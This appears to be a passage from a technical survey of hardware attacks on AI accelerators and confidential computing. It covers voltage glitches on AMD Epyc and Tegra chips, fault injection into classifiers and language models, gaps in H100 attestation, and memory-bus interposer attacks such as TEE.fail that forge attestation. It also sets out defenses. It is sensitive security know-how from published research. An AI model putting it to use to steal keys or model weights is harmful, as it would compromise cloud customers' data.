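*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a similar attack on server hardware. AMD's Epyc CPUs contain a security processor that manages the encryption keys of protected virtual machines. The researchers connected a $30 microcontroller to the wires through which the CPU controls its voltage regulator, and sent commands that briefly lowered the voltage. If the dip came at the right moment, the security processor accepted their key in place of AMD's and ran their firmware. The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc that supported protected virtual machines at the time.

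With this access, the host's operator could decrypt a customer's virtual machine. The researchers also extracted the secret keys used to sign the CPU's attestation reports. An attacker could extract such keys from his own CPU and use them against machines he can't physically reach.

Only 0.129% to 0.197% of attempts succeeded, depending on the CPU, but each attempt took about three seconds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

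1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.00129 probability of success and an attacker makes 1,100 attempts per hour, the chance of at least one success is about 76% after one hour and more than 99% after four. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes. Average waits calculated from the success rates alone would be 27 to 41 minutes, but the researchers note that the successes were not spread evenly over time.

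A low success rate protects a boot check much less than it protects a model's answer, because an attacker can restart a chip thousands of times but may get only one chance to change the answer to a particular request.

| Target | Source of the fault | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Image models on consumer GPUs (Qiu and colleagues) | Driver settings | 67.9% for a chosen wrong answer, on LeNet-5 |
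| Signature check on a Nexus 6 phone (VoltJockey) | Software voltage control | 4.6% |
| Startup of the Tegra X2, an edge chip (Bittner and colleagues) | Transistor on the board | Under 10 seconds, once tuned |
| Startup of AMD Epyc server CPUs (Buhren and Krachenfels) | Microcontroller on the regulator's control wires | 0.129% to 0.197% per attempt |

### Recent tests on AI hardware

In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used a single clock glitch to change the answer of an image classifier running on an FPGA. They aimed the glitch at the last step, which selects the class with the highest score. An error there changes the answer directly, even if all the earlier arithmetic was correct, so the attacker doesn't have to search the network for sensitive values.

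Faults can also leak a trained network's parameters, which earlier work cited in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) revealed by flipping the signs of numbers. The paper reports tests that fired electromagnetic pulses at the stick, a commercial USB accelerator for small devices. It cautions that fault rates from FPGAs don't apply directly to such chips, because some ways of causing faults on an FPGA, such as changing the memory that defines its circuits, don't exist on a chip with fixed circuits.

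Faults are harder to time when the target is a language model on a GPU. *FATCAT* (2026) injected faults into a real GPU running language models, using the chip's own electromagnetic emissions to time them. The moment at which the GPU uses a given weight depends on the length of the prompt, and it varies between runs because the GPU doesn't schedule its work identically each time. The uncertainty is greater for deeper layers. *FATCAT* therefore also simulated faults by changing bits in software, which indicates what an attacker could do with more precise timing than current equipment allows.

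There is little evidence on data-center accelerators, and none of the boot attacks described here targeted an H100 or a similar chip. The AMD result shows that a large server processor can be vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about the H100's security processors, which have a different design. Power delivery also differs, and because an H100 can draw several hundred amps at full load, a small transistor is unlikely to pull down its main supply. But the chip draws much less during startup, and its security processors may have a separate supply that is easier to disturb.

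### Locking the power controls

The simplest defense against software attacks is for the chip to reject unsafe settings. Limiting voltage and frequency separately is not enough, since two permitted values can be unsafe together. Qiu and colleagues suggest a fixed table of safe voltage-frequency pairs, enforced by the GPU's hardware because a malicious operator could change the driver. The table would need some margin for hot or aging chips, and this margin would slightly reduce speed or increase power use.

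Preventing software from changing the voltage doesn't stop an attacker with physical access to the board. Buhren and Krachenfels cite VoltPillager, an attack on Intel CPUs that sent commands directly to the voltage regulator and so worked even on machines with this protection. Encrypting or signing the commands would not solve the problem either, because the attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator into the chip would make voltage attacks harder, but electromagnetic pulses would still work.

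For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested that device makers cover the sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy and metal shields. This slows an attacker who has a few minutes with a robot, but Bittner and colleagues point out that a thief who wants the keys from one chip could move it to a custom board.

### Sensors and repeated checks

A chip can detect many faults by monitoring its own timing. One type of sensor sends a test signal through a circuit path slightly slower than any the chip uses for real work. If the voltage drops or the clock speeds up, the test signal is the first to arrive late, and the chip can stop before it uses a wrong result. Other sensors measure the voltage directly. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply monitor another for glitches, so that a single dip doesn't disable both the sensor and the circuit it protects. Some glitches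 may still be too short or too unusual for a given sensor to detect, and a pulse aimed at one corner of the chip may not reach the sensor.

Researchers are also trying to use sensors to check a model's arithmetic. *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) uses voltage sensors to detect faults in accelerators for neural networks with one-bit values. These accelerators are simpler than GPUs, so the method would need testing on a GPU.

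Startup code can resist glitches by running every check twice. If each check needs its own glitch and each glitch works with probability 0.00129, both work in about 1.7 of every million attempts. At 1,100 attempts per hour, the average wait grows from under an hour to about 23 days. The gain is smaller if one long dip can disrupt both checks, so programmers often put a random delay between them. They can also represent "valid" and "invalid" with numbers that differ in many bits, so a small error doesn't turn one into the other.

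Bittner and colleagues found most of these precautions in the leaked startup code of the Tegra X1+, an updated version of the X2's predecessor, but the X2 lacked them. They take very little computing time, so the main obstacle is that the manufacturer has to include them before making the chip.

### Checksums on matrix products

Repeating every calculation would halve a model's speed. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, a checksum is much cheaper. Take this product:

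[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. The chip can calculate these sums another way, by adding up the columns of the first matrix, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying by the second matrix:

(4, 6) × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = (4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8) = (62, 72)

Suppose a fault turns the 50 into 58. The second column of the result adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the chip detects an error in that column.

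Row sums can locate the error. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives 41 and 93. The rows of the faulty result add up to 41 and 101. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 8 repairs it.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and calculating the expected column sums of the product takes another n². For n = 4,096, that adds about 0.02% to the multiplications. The true overhead is higher because the GPU also has to add up the columns, and rereading the numbers can take longer than adding them.

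The sums rarely match exactly on a real GPU because the two calculations round fractions differently. The check has to allow a small difference, so it misses small errors, though these are the least likely to change a model's answer. Two errors in one column can cancel out, for example if one adds 8 and the other subtracts 8. Row sums catch this unless the errors also cancel within each row.

The column check misses weights that were already wrong before the multiplication. If the second matrix holds the weights and its 8 has become a 9, both calculations use the 9 and agree. The operator can catch this by calculating the row sums of the weights from a trusted copy and storing them safely. The stored sums still give expected totals of 41 and 93, but the rows of the new result add up to 43 and 97. The same check would catch many of the weight changes that Rowhammer causes.

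An attacker with good timing could try to skip the checksum comparison, just as he would skip a signature check. Checksums also don't cover the final choice of the highest score, which Malik and colleagues targeted with their glitch. That step is short enough that the chip can do it twice with little delay.

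## How a chip proves its identity and firmware, and what the proof leaves out

A customer who rents a cloud GPU can't inspect the card or watch it start up, so they would not notice a glitch attack on its startup code. Attestation gives them some evidence. The GPU sends a signed report of its identity and firmware, and the customer checks it before sending any secrets.

Attestation relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one bit of the data changes the hash. A device creates a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization.

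### From power-on to an encrypted session

Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how an H100 proves its identity and what firmware it runs. NVIDIA signs the firmware, and each stage of startup checks the next. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. That processor's permanent startup code also checks it, so a forged version has to pass both checks.

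The Foundation Security Processor then checks a small loader for the GPU System Processor, and the loader checks the main firmware. The GPU copies each file out of main memory before checking it, so the host's operator cannot swap the file afterwards.

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU, but the GPU doesn't sign its reports with this key. At startup, it combines its built-in secret with hashes of certain firmware to create an attestation key:

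attestation key = f(built-in secret, firmware hashes)

The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the certificate also identifies the firmware. Changing that firmware changes the attestation key.

This attestation certificate is the first in a chain of five. The others belong to the device, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The GPU supplies the attestation and device certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier (the program that checks the report) replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't pass off a false root as NVIDIA's.

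The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of firmware or configuration data. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and signs for each version of the driver and the VBIOS, the card's startup firmware. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificates have been revoked.

During startup, the GPU and the driver in the customer's virtual machine agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the temporary keys that protect data sent between them. Each data channel also counts its messages, so a message resent by an attacker fails its check. Once attestation succeeds, the customer can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work.

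The CPU has to be verified too. NVIDIA says its remote verifier checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU, which protects the virtual machine with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The virtual machine holds the keys and the plaintext data, so an attacker who breaks into it doesn't need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues list a dozen published studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

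### One verification

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 to process patient records. The hospital's virtual machine generates a random number, called a nonce, and requests a report from the GPU that includes it. A genuine, up-to-date GPU passes every check. The table shows what happens in other cases.

| GPU | Result |
|---|---|
| Fake, with certificates its maker invented | Fails: the chain doesn't lead to NVIDIA's root |
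| Fake, with certificates copied from a real GPU | Fails: it lacks the private key, so its signature is wrong |
| Fake, with an old report from a real GPU | Fails: the nonce is wrong |
| Genuine, but NVIDIA has revoked its certificate | Fails the revocation check |
| Genuine, with altered firmware | Should fail the signature check at startup; if it runs anyway, its hashes should not match |
| Genuine, with old firmware whose reference values NVIDIA has revoked | Fails the revocation check on the reference values |
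| Genuine, with old firmware that NVIDIA still accepts | Passes |

Old firmware can pass attestation because the verifier checks it against the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports. NVIDIA doesn't say this directly, but it follows from the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says the lookup of these values can fail if confidential computing doesn't support the version, and NVIDIA tells users to stop using a version once its reference values are revoked. Until they are revoked, an operator could install an older signed version with a known flaw and still pass attestation, unless the chip blocks downgrades.

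Customers can prevent this by setting a minimum version. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the verifier's outputs, includes the driver and VBIOS version numbers and whether the GPU's debugging features are on. Customers with secrets to protect should check the debugging status.

The operator controls the network and could interfere with the revocation check. Replaying an old "good" answer doesn't work, because this request has its own nonce. If the operator blocks the request, the verifier stops with an error, so the operator can keep the hospital from using the GPU but can't make a revoked one pass.

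The whole proof depends on NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, signs its certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Using another company's verifier doesn't remove this dependence. Intel offers one that runs on the customer's side, but it still gets reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

### A false alarm from repaired memory

A GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA repairs faulty HBM3 memory on some Hopper GPUs by setting fuses in the chip that permanently turn off the bad channels. Setting these fuses also changes some of the values that attestation measures. NVIDIA acknowledged in an advisory that drivers before version 550.127.05 didn't recognize the new values, so repaired GPUs failed attestation even though they worked normally.

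The customer would see only a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists wrong settings, altered hardware or software, and malicious activity among the possible causes. It advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and if the error persists, to stop using the GPU and report the error to the machine's owner.

This advice works poorly in both cases. Resetting a repaired GPU doesn't help, because the fuses are permanent. And if the GPU really has been altered, the machine's owner may be the attacker. A dishonest operator could also point to the advisory to explain away a real problem. The customer can test that explanation by installing a newer driver, since a mismatch that remains after the update must have another cause. Some versions of NVIDIA's verifier also show which records failed and what values they contained.

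### What passes unnoticed

The HBM3 case shows that attestation can detect some hardware changes, but only those that affect a measured value. A magnetic probe over the chip changes no firmware or settings, so the GPU produces the same report with or without it. The same is true of a device that only records traffic on a cable or memory bus.

Attestation also can't detect a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA has approved, because the flawed code matches the reference values. The driver bugs behind the GPUBreach attack, for example, were in NVIDIA's own software. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) argues that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it. A customer may know that a hash matches without knowing what the code does, and NVIDIA keeps most of the code for its security processors secret.

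The attestation report describes the GPU at the moment it answers the request. If someone flips a bit in a model's weights an hour later, the firmware hashes stay the same. The customer can repeat attestation regularly to catch later firmware changes, but has to check the weights separately.

If a voltage glitch during startup only makes the GPU skip a signature check, altered firmware can load, but its hashes should still differ from the expected ones. If the glitch gives an attacker control of the code that measures the firmware, that code can report the expected hashes instead. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report on another machine, without using the GPU.

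The attestation report also doesn't show where the GPU is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this gap and adds that NVIDIA's attestation isn't available to an ordinary tenant on a consumer Blackwell card.

### What Gu and colleagues found on the H100

A valid report is most useful if the GPU's protections work as NVIDIA describes. Gu and colleagues tested those for data passing between the virtual machine and the GPU. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepted calls from its closed-source software.

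The researchers began with the GPU's control registers, which an operator can normally read and change over PCIe. Confidential mode is supposed to block access to most of them. The researchers read the entire 16 MB register area four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned nonzero values, compared with 1,042 reads, or about 0.02%, with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the ones that still returned nonzero values are dangerous.

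They then examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so all of this data passes through shared memory that the operator can read and change.

| Path | What the operator can see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted; queue positions and headers readable and changeable |
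| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted; timing distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Memory error reports | Contents encrypted; a counter shows when errors occur |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Setup commands readable but signed; some queue data and completion signals unprotected |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Commands readable but signed; completion signals unprotected |
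| CUDA, which carries prompts, weights and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The most serious confirmed problem is in the command path. An operator who changes the queue positions might make the GPU run commands out of order, repeat them or skip them. The operator first has to find the queue in a large memory, which is easy because the table that locates it begins with its own address. A program can check the start of each memory page until it finds one that begins with that page's own address.

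None of this let the researchers read prompts or weights, but the path that carries this data was also the one they could examine least. They saw NVIDIA's software fetch encryption keys for that path, and argue that the software must encrypt the data for the design to work. The inference is reasonable, but nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm it from the published code. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue data as well.

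Like NVIDIA's threat model, their analysis excludes opening the chip's package, probing HBM and denial of service. Intel (2025) similarly excludes attacks that use a device to tap its CPUs' memory bus. The companies don't promise to stop the attacks they exclude, but the exclusions aren't evidence that those attacks are difficult.

### Open designs and other companies

Outsiders can examine some roots of trust much more closely. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is an open design for a security block that manufacturers can build into larger chips. OpenTitan, a project of Google and the nonprofit lowRISC, covers a complete security chip. Both publish their circuit designs and code, so before a chip is made, researchers can look for weaknesses like the missing glitch protections in NVIDIA's Tegra X2. However, researchers can't tell from a published design whether the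 factory followed it.

AMD has published source code for the firmware behind SEV-SNP, the CPU half of many confidential GPU systems. Google and Amazon describe the security chips, Titan and Nitro, that check their servers' firmware. Amazon's system can also sign statements about a customer's virtual machine, but a signature from the company that runs the server is weaker evidence that the company itself hasn't tampered with it. When a customer uses an H100 in Google's cloud, by contrast, the GPU's signature comes from NVIDIA.

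### Several GPUs at once

Attestation is more complicated when a model runs on several GPUs. On Hopper, NVIDIA handles this with Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them to one virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, the verifier checks the switches as well as the GPUs.

Unlike Hopper, Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, so customers can share a server. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two protected virtual machines at once on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Each could see only its own two GPUs. Within one virtual machine, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB per second.

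Customers still have to trust the operator's Fabric Manager, the program that configures the switches. The GPUs' attestation doesn't cover this program or the routing tables it creates. Encryption should protect data that goes to the wrong GPU, but customers can't verify the route.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 does, though its researchers had no B100 to test in confidential mode. Yin and Wang write that the GPU blocks outside access to this memory but doesn't encrypt it, citing Gu and colleagues, who studied only the H100. Yin and Wang's speed tests are consistent with unencrypted memory, but fast encryption hardware could produce the same results. Encryption matters mainly against an attacker who can probe the memory directly, since blocking access over PCIe doesn't stop a probe.

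Trusted I/O would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link, removing the shared memory where Gu and colleagues found most of the leaks. Blackwell's hardware is meant to support it, but the researchers found that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used shared memory. Linux added its first support for Trusted I/O in February 2026.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and GPU, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang measured the slowdown on the B300, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured it on the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

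| Workload | GPU | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | B300 | 0.2% |
| Language model with a steady, limited number of requests | B300 | 1.1% |
| Dense language models, default settings | B300 | 13–14% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, default settings | B300 | 25–28% |
| Small language model on one GPU, unmodified software | B200 | 34–39% |
| Mixture-of-experts model on four or eight GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 1.5–3% |
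| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the large losses to the extra time each GPU command takes in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds. One of their models needed about 185 commands for each step of its reply, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. The model therefore lost about a third of its speed.

Operators can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling many commands into one. They can also move data transfers to a separate CPU thread, so the main program doesn't wait for them. With these changes, Asad and Grunseid reduced the slowdown on a single GPU to about 1% for most workloads. Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown more to small data transfers than to commands, but they also recovered much of the lost speed by changing how the software schedules its work. They cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter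 model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small transfers take about four times as long. Training still loses 10% to 13% of its performance because it depends heavily on this traffic.

Both teams work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, Phala and Confidential.ai, and neither tested whether the protections stop an attacker. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, and one GPU's results don't reliably predict another's. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the B300, because a faster GPU spends a larger share of its time waiting for the CPU.

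## Probes on memory buses and interconnects

Confidential computing encrypts main memory and the PCIe link because both are outside the chips, where someone who opens the server can tap them. The usual tool is an interposer, here a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, or between a card and its slot. In 2025, three attacks with cheap interposers broke the protection of main memory. One also let an attacker run GPU work unprotected and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

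### What the wires carry

A memory bus carries commands, addresses and data, so for each access an observer sees whether the processor is reading or writing, where, when, and what bits cross the wires. Encryption hides only the data. *SecDDR* (2022), a research design for a safer memory bus, notes that command types and traffic flow remain observable. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used the addresses as a side channel.

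Memory addresses can reveal data even when the contents of memory are encrypted. A language model, for example, converts each token into numbers by reading one row of a large table. If the model runs on a CPU, the address of that row could identify the token. The processor's caches hide some of these reads. The memory controller also reorders requests, but only within tens of bus cycles, which the 2019 paper found too short to hide accesses that are hundreds of instructions apart. The paper concludes that a complete defense needs a constant flow of traffic, which would mean sending dummy requests whenever the program is idle.

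PCIe carries packets, each with a header giving its destination and length. In 2020, Xing Hu and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's K40 and inferred a network's topology partly from bus recordings. The amount of data a layer reads and writes reveals the layer's size, and a later read of the same data shows which layer comes next. The Hermes attack by Zhu and colleagues in 2021 could reconstruct whole networks because PCIe carried the weights and commands in plaintext.

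In confidential mode, the same recording contains ciphertext, so the Hermes method no longer recovers the model's weights. The observer still learns the size and timing of transfers. Encryption on each channel uses a message counter, so sending the same prompt twice produces different ciphertext. Main memory encryption on current servers has no such counter.

### Building a dictionary without the key

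Intel's and AMD's servers encrypt main memory with a deterministic method. The ciphertext depends on three things only:

ciphertext = E(key, address, value)

If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. Suppose a program uses one memory location for numbers from 0 to 3. An observer who knows when the program writes each number can record its ciphertext, shown here as a made-up two-character code.

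| Value | Ciphertext at address 100 | Ciphertext at address 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9C | 41 |
| 1 | 27 | E8 |
| 2 | B5 | 0D |
| 3 | 6E | 7A |

Later, the program writes a secret to address 100, two bits at a time, and the observer sees B5, 27, B5, 6E. The observer looks these up in the dictionary and gets 2, 1, 2, 3, or 10011011 in binary, without ever learning the encryption key. The same values produce different codes at address 200, so each address needs its own dictionary.

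Real blocks are 16 bytes long. Intel (2026) explains that each 64-byte line of memory consists of four such blocks, each with a separate dictionary. A block can hold 2¹²⁸ different values, so a dictionary works only where a program uses a few of them. A block holds eight 16-bit model weights, which have too many combinations to list. Cryptographic code is a better target because it often picks its next value from a small table.

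Programmers can make the dictionary harder to build by adding random data to each block. Intel warns that random data added just once only makes the dictionary larger, and that it has to change with every write. Researchers have suggested putting a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a few keys but not for a model.

### Counters and integrity checks

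Hardware can solve the problem by including a fresh counter in the encryption:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, value)

The counter increases with each write, so the same value encrypts differently each time and an attacker can't build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values. A separate integrity check detects tampering by storing a keyed code with each line of memory, as in the checksum defense against Rowhammer. If someone changes the line, the code no longer matches.

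The integrity check can't detect an attacker restoring an old line together with its old authentication code, because the two still match. To detect this, the processor needs the line's latest counter. PCIe encryption does this with little overhead, since messages arrive in order and each side needs only one running count per channel. Memory needs a counter for every location, and the attacker must not be able to roll those counters back. An 8-byte counter for each 64-byte line would take 128 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory. Designs can share counters between lines, but the processor still has to fetch and verify them.

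Intel's SGX, a technology for protecting part of a program, first appeared on desktop and laptop CPUs with encryption that varied on every write. It covered only 256 MB of memory according to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, or 512 MB according to the TEE.fail researchers. Intel dropped the variation on each write when it moved SGX to servers with up to a terabyte of encrypted memory.

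Some newer Xeon CPUs have an optional integrity mode without counters. It keeps a 28- or 29-bit code (Intel gives both lengths) in the memory's ECC bits, so it uses no extra bandwidth but leaves less room for error correction. Intel rates the mode's confidentiality and integrity protection against physical attacks as "partial". The mode does not protect against replayed data.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

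All three 2025 attacks require control of the server's software and physical access to its memory. A dishonest operator has both, while a visiting technician may have only one.

| Attack | Memory | Interposer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Alters addresses | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Only listens | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Only listens | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

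Battering RAM uses an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same physical memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the CPU does not block. Server firmware checks for such overlaps at startup, but the interposer creates them afterwards. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Intel says its integrity mode gives additional protection against attacks that use overlapping addresses.

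WireTap and TEE.fail build dictionaries without changing anything in memory, so integrity checks cannot detect them. The 2019 method of recording bus traffic cost about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer and recording setup for under $1,000, using secondhand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Goodin reports that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

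The researchers' interposer could monitor only one memory channel, but Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels, to run SGX or TDX. They therefore changed the operating system so that it placed the data they wanted on the monitored module. They also forced the CPU to fetch that data from memory instead of from its caches.

Their main target was the Intel software that signs attestation keys. An ECDSA signature, the type used here, depends on a private key d and a one-time secret number k. The software computes with k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a small table. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts as the software filled the table and recognized them when it used the entries, which gave them k. The private key then follows from public values:

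d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s make up the signature, h is a hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. The attack needed only one signing operation.

Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the machine's own software, but the ciphertext still crosses the bus. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, so it would have resisted an ordinary timing attack.

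### From a CPU key to an unprotected GPU

Intel has certified the stolen key, which belongs to a real, fully updated server. The key is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker who has it can create a new signing key and produce valid-looking TDX reports on any CPU, even one from another manufacturer.

The GPU attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker starts an ordinary virtual machine and signs a report describing it as a protected one that runs the software the customer expects.
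2. The customer asks for proof of the GPU and sends a nonce.
3. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in another computer and returns the signed report.
4. Both reports pass, so the customer sends secrets to a machine where the attacker can read everything.

Normally, software inside the protected virtual machine sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, and the CPU's report is the customer's only evidence that this software is genuine. The GPU's own report identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the virtual machine using it. An attacker who forges the CPU's report can therefore pass along a genuine report from a GPU that isn't doing the customer's work, without opening that GPU or breaking its keys.

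Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Because they borrowed the report, they did not need their own GPU, and they wrote on their website, "we don't even own a GPU to begin with". According to Goodin, the researchers attacked copies of the services they studied, not the live ones.

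A company that releases a model's decryption key only after attestation would hand that key to the attacker. Tying the GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop an attacker from borrowing one, but not an attacker who owns a suitable GPU, because the fake virtual machine could open a real encrypted session with that GPU and hold the session keys.

The researchers showed this chain with Intel CPUs. Intel's design keeps the attestation key in main memory during use, where an interposer can reach it. TEE.fail did not extract the equivalent AMD key, but an interposer can still take secrets from AMD customers' virtual machines, and the voltage attack by Buhren and Krachenfels extracted attestation keys from earlier Epyc CPUs.

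### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel points out that it described the limits of this encryption in 2021, and it declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of owning a server. AMD added that its encryption does protect memory from someone who reads the modules after the machine is off.

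Researchers reply that many customers buy these products because they don't want to trust the operator. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, told Goodin that protection from physical access was "the entire point". Chuang and colleagues describe services that accept any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. One of them, BuilderNet, assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang's team showed that a malicious operator could learn BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users.

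Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company that guards its buildings and checks its staff. Confidential computing still protects that customer against intruders and dishonest administrators who can't get near the hardware. The published warning about the exclusion is much less helpful to a customer who has read misleading marketing. Goodin found that more than a dozen organizations described the protection in confusing or false terms, and quotes an NVIDIA claim that it covers "anyone with physical access to the servers".

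NVIDIA's position is also hard to reconcile with that of the CPU makers. NVIDIA aims to stop interposers on main memory, but the CPU encrypts that memory, and the CPU makers treat all interposers as out of scope. An attack made with a soldering iron and secondhand equipment hardly counts as one of the "sophisticated" physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security, together with protections such as TDX, reduces the risk to GPUs.

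Guarding the building leaves two gaps. A government could order the cloud company to carry out the attack. An attacker who has the attestation key can also remove the interposer and use the key elsewhere long after the visit.

### What changed in 2026

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a new attack that makes the missing counters a more serious weakness. An interposer costing under $200 silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the old ciphertext stays in memory and the processor later accepts it as current.

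Suppose protected software changes a page table entry to point from page 20 to page 28. If the interposer drops that write, the CPU keeps using page 20, which may by then belong to the attacker. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, used dropped page table writes to take full control of virtual machines protected by TDX and to forge attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. Intel's integrity mode would probably not detect a dropped write by itself, because the old data still matches its old integrity code. Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope.

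No software update can replace the encryption circuits in existing CPUs. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change them through microcode, the CPU's updatable internal instructions. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix "not realistic as of 2026". SecDDR would put keys and security circuits on the memory modules, which would identify themselves to the processor at every power-up. This requires both new modules and new CPUs. Intel plans to end SGX after its Diamond Rapids CPUs and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel did not give security as a reason. The change alone won't stop interposers, since TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

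The practical change in 2026 was to ask who owns the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already pointed out that attestation reveals nothing about a server's surroundings, so customers have to trust its location. Several schemes now try to supply that information:

| Scheme | Who confirms the machine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, with a signed certificate | Intel CPUs only |
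| AMD's VLEK | AMD, with a key for a registered cloud company | AMD CPUs; meant for cloud companies |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that votes on a shared register of machines | Costly checks, including visits |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization, with its own certificates | Relies on that organization's physical security |

In TEE Anchor, a scheme from the Japanese company Acompany, the CPU's owner signs a certificate for its unique number. During attestation, the customer checks that the number in the CPU's report matches one on a certificate from an owner such as a cloud company. An attacker who steals a key from their own server can still forge a report, but Intel's certificate for that key contains the number of the attacker's CPU, which the cloud company never signed. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra time per check on Intel systems. Sakurai tested support for Arm's technology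 only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. AMD's scheme predates the 2025 attacks.

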